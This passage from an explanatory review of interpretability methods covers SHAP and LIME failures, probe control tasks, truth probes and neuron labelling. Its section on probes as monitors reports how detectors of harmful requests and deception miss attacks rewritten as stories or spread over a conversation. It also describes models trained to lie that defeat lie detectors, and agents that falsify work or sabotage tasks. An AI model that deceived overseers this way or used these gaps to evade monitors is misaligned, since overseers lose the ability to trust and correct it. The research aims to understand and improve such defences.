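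One attempted repair combines LIME and SHAP because they fail differently. LIME works until the attacker's detector of artificial records is quite accurate and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS attack and then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanations were right more than 80 per cent of the time until the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. SHLIME may make a known attack harder, but nobody has shown that it would stop an attacker who expected it. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built against LIME or SHAP alone and concede that a fair test needs one designed for the combination. They also haven't checked how well SHLIME explains ordinary models, and it is hard to say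 what a slope multiplied by a share of a difference would mean to a user.

### Conflicting explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between explanation methods that arise without an attacker. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

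Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are debt (−), income (+) and savings (+). Their *feature agreement* is 2/3, because two of the three features are on both lists. *Sign agreement* is also 2/3, because both shared features have the same sign in each list. *Rank agreement* also requires the same position, and *signed rank agreement* requires the same position and sign, so both are 0. The other two, *rank correlation* and *pairwise rank agreement*, compare how the methods order a set of features that the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods order the same way.

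They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients) on four datasets and six types of model, from logistic regression to image networks. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The higher scores for feature agreement mean little, because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

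The results for photographs were different, and they show that disagreement depends heavily on what counts as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored whole regions of the image, and their top features matched 95 per cent of the time. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

To study how people settle these conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in only 7 per cent. Some cited a method's theory or how recently it had been published, others chose whichever explanation matched their intuition, and others said that LIME and SHAP were the usual tools for tabular data. Only 14 participants reported meeting disagreements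 in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The often-quoted figure of 86 per cent who had no principled method therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people. Still, choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition favours plausible explanations, and is a poor way to discover that a model works differently from what one expected.

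Sometimes SHAP even explains the same prediction differently from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the input fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times, each time with a new random background of 100 records, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials. In one example from German Credit, a model predicted with high confidence that an applicant should not get a loan. The main reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

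That example is not typical of the dataset. For the same type of neural network on German Credit and on a small diabetes dataset, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. On a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70 per cent, and the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. A more advanced way of choosing the background reduced that disagreement to 32 per cent. The SHAP values changed little between runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features had nearly equal values, so small changes were enough to reorder them. An applicant who sees only a ranked list would not know that the top few features were almost tied.

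Stable explanations can also be inaccurate. When Hwang and colleagues used a few cluster centres of the training data as the background, the results varied much less from run to run. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features often differed substantially from those found with the full training set. A larger random background can reduce the variation but takes more computing time. With 100 background records, explaining 9,000 test cases once already took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

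### What the proofs rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether attributions can answer a question that users often have: what would the model do if this one feature changed? Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j gets the same attribution as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but LIME doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

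The difficulty appears even in a model with a single feature, such as income. Completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal f(x) − E[f(X)]. If an applicant's score is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income gets +0.2, whether a small raise would increase the score or lower it. Changing the model's outputs only for very different incomes can also change the average, and therefore the attribution, without changing the model's behaviour near this applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to many features. For any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling with income, they construct a model with each behaviour so that both models get the same attribution.

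Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the attribution which behaviour the model has. Let *specificity* be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any model with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* its lowest chance of being right about any model with the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The result holds for any class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

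This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because both questions concern small changes near the input. No method did much better than chance on images. The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although they cover only small networks and two tasks.

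The consequences can be serious. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference isn't valid in general, and Létoffé and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two features that are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely:

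| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. As long as x₁ stays at 1, changing x₂ makes no difference, whereas changing x₁ raises the output to 3/2. The average output is ¾. It is 1 when x₁ = 1, and 5/4 when x₂ = 1. The SHAP values are therefore

- φ₁ = ½ (1 − ¾) + ½ (1 − 5/4) = ⅛ − ⅛ = 0
- φ₂ = ½ (5/4 − ¾) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

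x₁, the only feature that can change this output, gets zero credit, and the other feature gets all of it. The calculation is correct. Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output by ¼ and revealing it second lowers it by ¼, so the two effects average to zero.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. When they compared this version with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets, the average similarity of the rankings ranged from almost 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 out of 1 on iris flowers. The two definitions therefore often differ in practice, but the comparison can't show which is better for a given purpose, because the new scores are correct only by their own definition of importance.

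Another impossibility result, from May 2026, is about rankings of features for a model as a whole, for example by average absolute SHAP value. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a developer who retrains a model with a different random seed. They list three things one might want from a ranking:

- It is *faithful* if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model in question gives j more importance.
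- It is *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

No ranking can have all three properties if two retrained models, f and f′, disagree about a pair:

φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′)

The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say j. A stable ranking must then also put j first for f′, but a faithful ranking of f′ must put k first. Caraker and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

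Retrained models can easily disagree in this way when features are correlated, because a model can get much the same information from either one. In lending data, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income are often strongly correlated, and which one ranks higher may depend on the random seed. If the two features are fully interchangeable, their order reverses in half of all pairs of retrained models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the features cannot be separated.

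Caraker and colleagues point out that the theorem is not a criticism of SHAP in particular. It also doesn't affect everyone who uses a ranking. A scientist who uses the ranking to decide which factors matter in the world needs an answer that would still hold if the model were retrained, but an applicant who wants to know why a bank's current model refused a loan does not. The averaged ranking suits the scientist better, but it may misdescribe the model the bank is using.

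### When an attribution can be informative

One defence of these methods is that much of their disagreement arises because they measure different things. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues on COMPAS, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The first pair measures slopes. The second also accounts for the size of the feature's value, so a steep slope on a feature near zero can count for little. Similarly, a SHAP value depends on the background data with which the input is compared. A refused loan applicant might get one explanation when compared with all applicants and another when compared with those who got a loan, and both could be correct.

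This defence is convincing for many conflicts between methods, but not for the random differences between SHAP runs that draw their backgrounds from the same data. It also requires users to know which question a method answers, which they can't learn from a list headed "most important features".

The attack, the reruns and the proof all point to the same problem, which is that SHAP explains a prediction for one input by using the model's outputs on other inputs, some of them far away or unrealistic. Slack and colleagues deliberately changed those outputs, Hwang and colleagues changed which inputs SHAP used, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that distant outputs can determine the attribution whatever the model does nearby. LIME has a milder version of the problem because it concentrates on nearby copies, but these can be unrealistic too. In each case, the attribution can change while the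 behaviour the user cares about stays the same.

If the user can state that behaviour precisely, they can often test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that contain a watermark on an X-ray. The user can vary those pixels and query the model again to see whether the watermark affects the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a meaningful effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, but it has a guarantee that SHAP lacks.

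Günther and colleagues, in work first posted in August 2025, instead ask what a user can learn from an attribution when something is already known about the model. They start with all the models of a given type that make the observed prediction, and call an explanation *informative* if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that these models could produce on a sample of other inputs. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for an input depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with it. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other inputs in tiny regions, give them any predictions, and still produce the same SHAP values. Collecting explanations for any number of additional inputs doesn't help.

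The result reverses when the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K end points, so a large enough sample can use them all up and leave no freedom to adjust the SHAP values. Gradients are likewise informative when they can change only at a limited rate from one input to the next. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations can be good heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. But ruling out a single pattern of predictions is a very weak requirement, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. An explanation meets even this requirement only if its recipient knows how complex the model can be, and a refused loan applicant is unlikely to have been told.

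## Control tasks for probes: what a network encodes and what it uses

Unlike LIME and SHAP, probes work on a network's activations. Researchers often took a probe's high accuracy as proof that the network had learned grammar or facts. Since 2019, tests have shown that a probe can also succeed by memorizing words, by finding information the network never uses, or by detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Probes remain popular, and researchers increasingly use them to flag harmful requests and deception with little compute, but they can now draw only narrower conclusions from a probe's success.

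### How researchers train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher runs thousands of labelled sentences through the model without changing its weights and records the activation vector h for each word at one layer. The probe then learns to predict the labels from these vectors, and the researcher measures its accuracy on new sentences. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*, which for a yes-or-no property computes

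p = σ(w·h + b)

Training adjusts only w and b. A *multilayer probe* is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers of its own.

The probe receives only activations, so if it can tell nouns from verbs, the information must be in them. Its success doesn't show that the network has worked out the grammar, although many researchers drew that conclusion. Activations usually also reveal which word the network is processing, so with enough labelled examples, a probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. Such a probe could also learn to label nouns and verbs from the raw text, without the network.

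### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. In their *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 real part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. No network could have learned these labels from language, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. They defined *selectivity* as

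selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 training sentences. They also trained probes to find which word each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". In the control version, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

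| Probe | Parts of speech | Control | Selectivity | Grammatical links | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for links) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On parts of speech, the multilayer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The multilayer probe also learned the random links slightly better than the real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. *Dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did little to improve the selectivity of multilayer probes. Selectivity improved much more on parts of speech when the hidden layer was cut to 10 neurons, and on links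 when training penalized large weights.

Selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, which suggests that the first represents them better. The probe scored 96.3 on a version of the network with an untrained layer, so the second layer seemed to have gained almost nothing from training. But selectivity was highest for the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on information the network has computed from context.

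### What selectivity can establish

If selectivity is low, a researcher can't tell whether the network or the probe is responsible for high accuracy. High selectivity makes it much less plausible that the probe memorized a label for each word, but other explanations remain possible. A probe for past tense could be highly selective and still be detecting words like "yesterday". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, therefore goes too far in stating that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

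The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control label never changes, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that prompts the language model itself scored 74 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. That result casts doubt on the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that memorizes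 a long list takes a lot of information to transmit.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The score is *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, and guessing would give 0.5. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average in the two models tested. Position cannot explain that advantage, though another shortcut that the researchers did not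 control for could.

### Encoded but unused

Even if a probe finds a real property in the activations, the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present in other sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network of the same type trained on an equal number of ordinary sentence pairs and 50 per cent for guessing.

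Across four types of network and three properties, probes recovered a property the network didn't need 72 to 83 per cent of the time. The probes couldn't have done this by memorizing words, because the words that carried the property in their training data did not reappear in their test data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 71 per cent, but was still about the same whether or not the property could help. The networks were small and predate transformers, so the numbers may not carry over to current models. But the results show that a network doesn't necessarily use what a probe finds in it.

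Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property and measuring the damage. They first trained a linear probe for the property. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Then w·h′ = 0, so that direction no longer carries information. They trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

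They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy before the removal. The accuracy was so high because BERT could see the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
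| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes easily found where phrases start and end in BERT's representations, yet removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT probably uses it. The damage from removing information about grammatical links is much weaker evidence of use, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was almost as destructive.

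The finding about phrases also has limits. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. For phrase ends, the drop was 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method leaves in anything a linear probe can't find, and it removes any other information that shares the same directions.

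### Probes for truth

Researchers overread probes in the same way when they began to look for truth in language models. A supervised truth probe needs statements that people have labelled true or false, so it can't be trained on questions people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They paired each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the probe wouldn't simply detect the last word.

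Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. For each pair it minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01.

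CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82 per cent. They argued that few features of a language model besides truth were likely to be consistent in this way.

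Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition doesn't single out truth. Take any way of sorting the questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the lowest possible. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many CCS probes then separated bananas from sheds perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance.

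Farquhar and colleagues next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. This is closer to a realistic failure, because a language model has to keep track of what many different people believe. They concede that the probes might only have been checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the final answer. In all these experiments, a probe trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the review was there, but CCS had no way to identify it as the information the researchers wanted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

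Labels don't fully solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes for LLaMA 30b on true and false statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes classified scientific statements they hadn't been trained on with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

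Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs of plain and negated statements. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The minimum is 50 because researchers choose whichever way of reading the probe's output is more accurate. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving nearly every plain statement a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0.

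They doubt that better data would fully solve this. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass the same tests as a probe for "true". It would also satisfy the consistency condition, since the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, always equals 1.

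### Probes as monitors

A company that wants to flag dangerous requests needs a detector that makes few mistakes on the requests it will receive. It can use one without proving that its model represents those requests as dangerous. Probes suit this job because they read activations the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed probes Google now uses in Gemini. The paper compares a linear probe, an improved probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

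| Error rate (per cent) | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
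| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens hardly affects the result. The improved probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It catches nearly all attacks in long prompts, even though it was trained only on short prompts, but it misses more than 40 per cent of attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues found no design that was best on every test. They recommend training on varied data and passing uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on about 8 per cent of prompts reduced errors further.

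Narrow training data can make a probe look far better than it is. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on new examples from the same collections, but the probes recognized only 0 to 43 per cent of the requests in two other harmful collections. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, usually scored above 95 per cent on the original collections. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the requests. They also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A probe trained to separate only two collections can use almost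 any difference between them, so these results are stronger evidence about the training data than about the limits of probes.

Results for deception depend just as much on the test:

- In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on data like their training data. On a role-playing dataset, the best score was 0.706.
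- In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold allowed 2 per cent false alarms, and only 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent.
- In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probes beat a strong language model at detecting sabotage with 1 per cent false alarms. On one large model, they flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began.

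The *AgentDecept* experiment also shows that a monitor can work well while revealing little about what a model believes. The deceptive agents ran on Gemini, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed a record of the agents' actions. The probe could detect falsified work without access to Gemini's internal state.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Choosing the best probe for each kind, with hindsight, raised AUROC by 0.108, while a single universal probe raised it by 0.032. A detector of false statements would also miss some deception, because some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

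A probe's failure on new data doesn't show that the information is gone, either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) collects cases in which a probe stopped working but a linear probe trained on more suitable data could still recover the answer. In one case, a change in writing style alone reduced probes to chance performance, and training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection.

The hardest test for a lie detector is a model trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes 13 versions of two language models trained to hide something, such as their knowledge of a user's gender. The researchers checked in the models' written reasoning that they still knew what they denied knowing. They scored detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. On models that were merely told to lie, detectors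 typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85, and did better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, an established probe scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, and a new one scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but the comparison was biased towards it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the lies. They conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other tools but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

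## Single neurons re-examined with new data and better tools

Probes usually combine hundreds or thousands of activations. In an older approach, researchers study one neuron at a time, find out what activates it and name it. Between 2017 and 2023, tests undermined many of these names, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups went back to studying neurons and reported that far more of them are interpretable than researchers had thought.

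Someone who calls a neuron a "car neuron" may be making three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the label fits the examples inspected, that it will also fit new data, and that the network needs the neuron to recognize cars.

### How a neuron gets its name

Most labels come from the few inputs in a large dataset that activate a neuron most strongly. With image networks, researchers also use *feature visualization*, which generates an image that activates the neuron strongly. They start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels x by a small step η in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a:

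x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Both methods show the neuron at its most active, which may be a tiny part of its normal behaviour.

A famous early success came in 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no labels for which reviews were favourable, yet one neuron tracked this closely. On film reviews from another site, a threshold on that neuron's activation separated positive from negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 neurons scored 92.9 per cent. When the researchers fixed the neuron at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews accordingly.

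Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the "sentiment neuron" from the classifier's inputs. Accuracy barely changed and sometimes improved. A classifier given 100 randomly chosen neurons also did better than one given the sentiment neuron alone. The label was fairly accurate, including on reviews from a new source, but much of the same information was available elsewhere in the network. The classifier was separate from the network, so this result doesn't contradict the neuron's effect on the text the network generated.

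### Selective neurons and important neurons

In 2018 Morcos, Barrett and colleagues asked more generally whether neurons with clear labels matter more than the rest. They measured a neuron's *class selectivity*, which has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe, as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class of images and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. They then ablated neurons in networks trained on handwritten digits and on two collections of photographs, and recorded the damage. Selectivity was a poor predictor of it. Neurons that responded to no class in particular could matter as much as the ones that were easy to name.

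Zhou, Sun and colleagues objected in the same year that accuracy averaged over all classes can hide what a neuron does. In their experiments, removing any one neuron hardly affected a network's overall accuracy but could greatly reduce its accuracy on a few classes. A cat neuron might therefore matter a lot for recognizing cats even if removing it barely changed the average over a thousand classes.

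Leavitt and Morcos went further in 2020 by discouraging selectivity during training. One network kept its accuracy when its neurons became less selective by a factor of 2.5, and another's accuracy improved by more than 2 per cent. Highly selective neurons evidently weren't necessary for these networks to classify well. This is compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues, because a network that does develop such neurons may still rely on them.

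### Labels that depend on the data

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in 2021 that a clear theme among the sentences that activate a neuron can be an artefact of the dataset. They found the sentences that most strongly activated individual BERT neurons in each of four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and books. For some neurons, the top sentences from each source shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between sources. A researcher with only one source would have confidently named the neuron after that source's theme, with no reason to doubt the name.

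Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this "interpretability illusion" partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, and any one dataset covers only some patches of the space of possible activations. Along any direction, the most extreme sentences are likely to come from the patch that extends furthest that way, so they will resemble one another. In another dataset, a different patch may extend furthest. This can happen even if the direction represents nothing in BERT, and they found the same effect with combinations of neurons. They recommend testing a label on several datasets. Some neurons may still have stable meanings, but a shared theme among a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that it has one.

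Generated images have a similar weakness. In 2023 Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added components to an image network that distinguished natural photographs from images produced by feature visualization. The network behaved normally on photographs, but its visualizations showed arbitrary pictures that the researchers had chosen. The attack on LIME and SHAP works similarly, by detecting an explainer's artificial queries and sending them to a harmless model.

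Ordinary networks contain no such switch, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified one, InceptionV1. They compared its internal activations for the visualization of a class with those for real photographs of that class. Through much of the network, the two sets of activations were no more alike than those for photographs of different classes. The researchers also proved that feature visualization can reliably predict a neuron's behaviour only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general, because knowing which input activates a neuron most reveals little about its response to other inputs unless one already knows something about the function it computes.

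Still, people can learn something from the generated images. In 2021, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants which of two photographs would activate a neuron more strongly. Participants who had seen generated images were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. As a baseline, the researchers also tested natural photographs that strongly activated the neuron, and participants who had seen these were right 92 per cent of the time.

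### Labels written by a language model

Reading neurons by hand takes too long in a large model. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work, using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 explained each neuron from passages that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The accuracy of those predictions determined the explanation's score. Researchers later used much the same procedure for SAE latents.

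Most of GPT-4's explanations of neurons were poor. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, they accounted for more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

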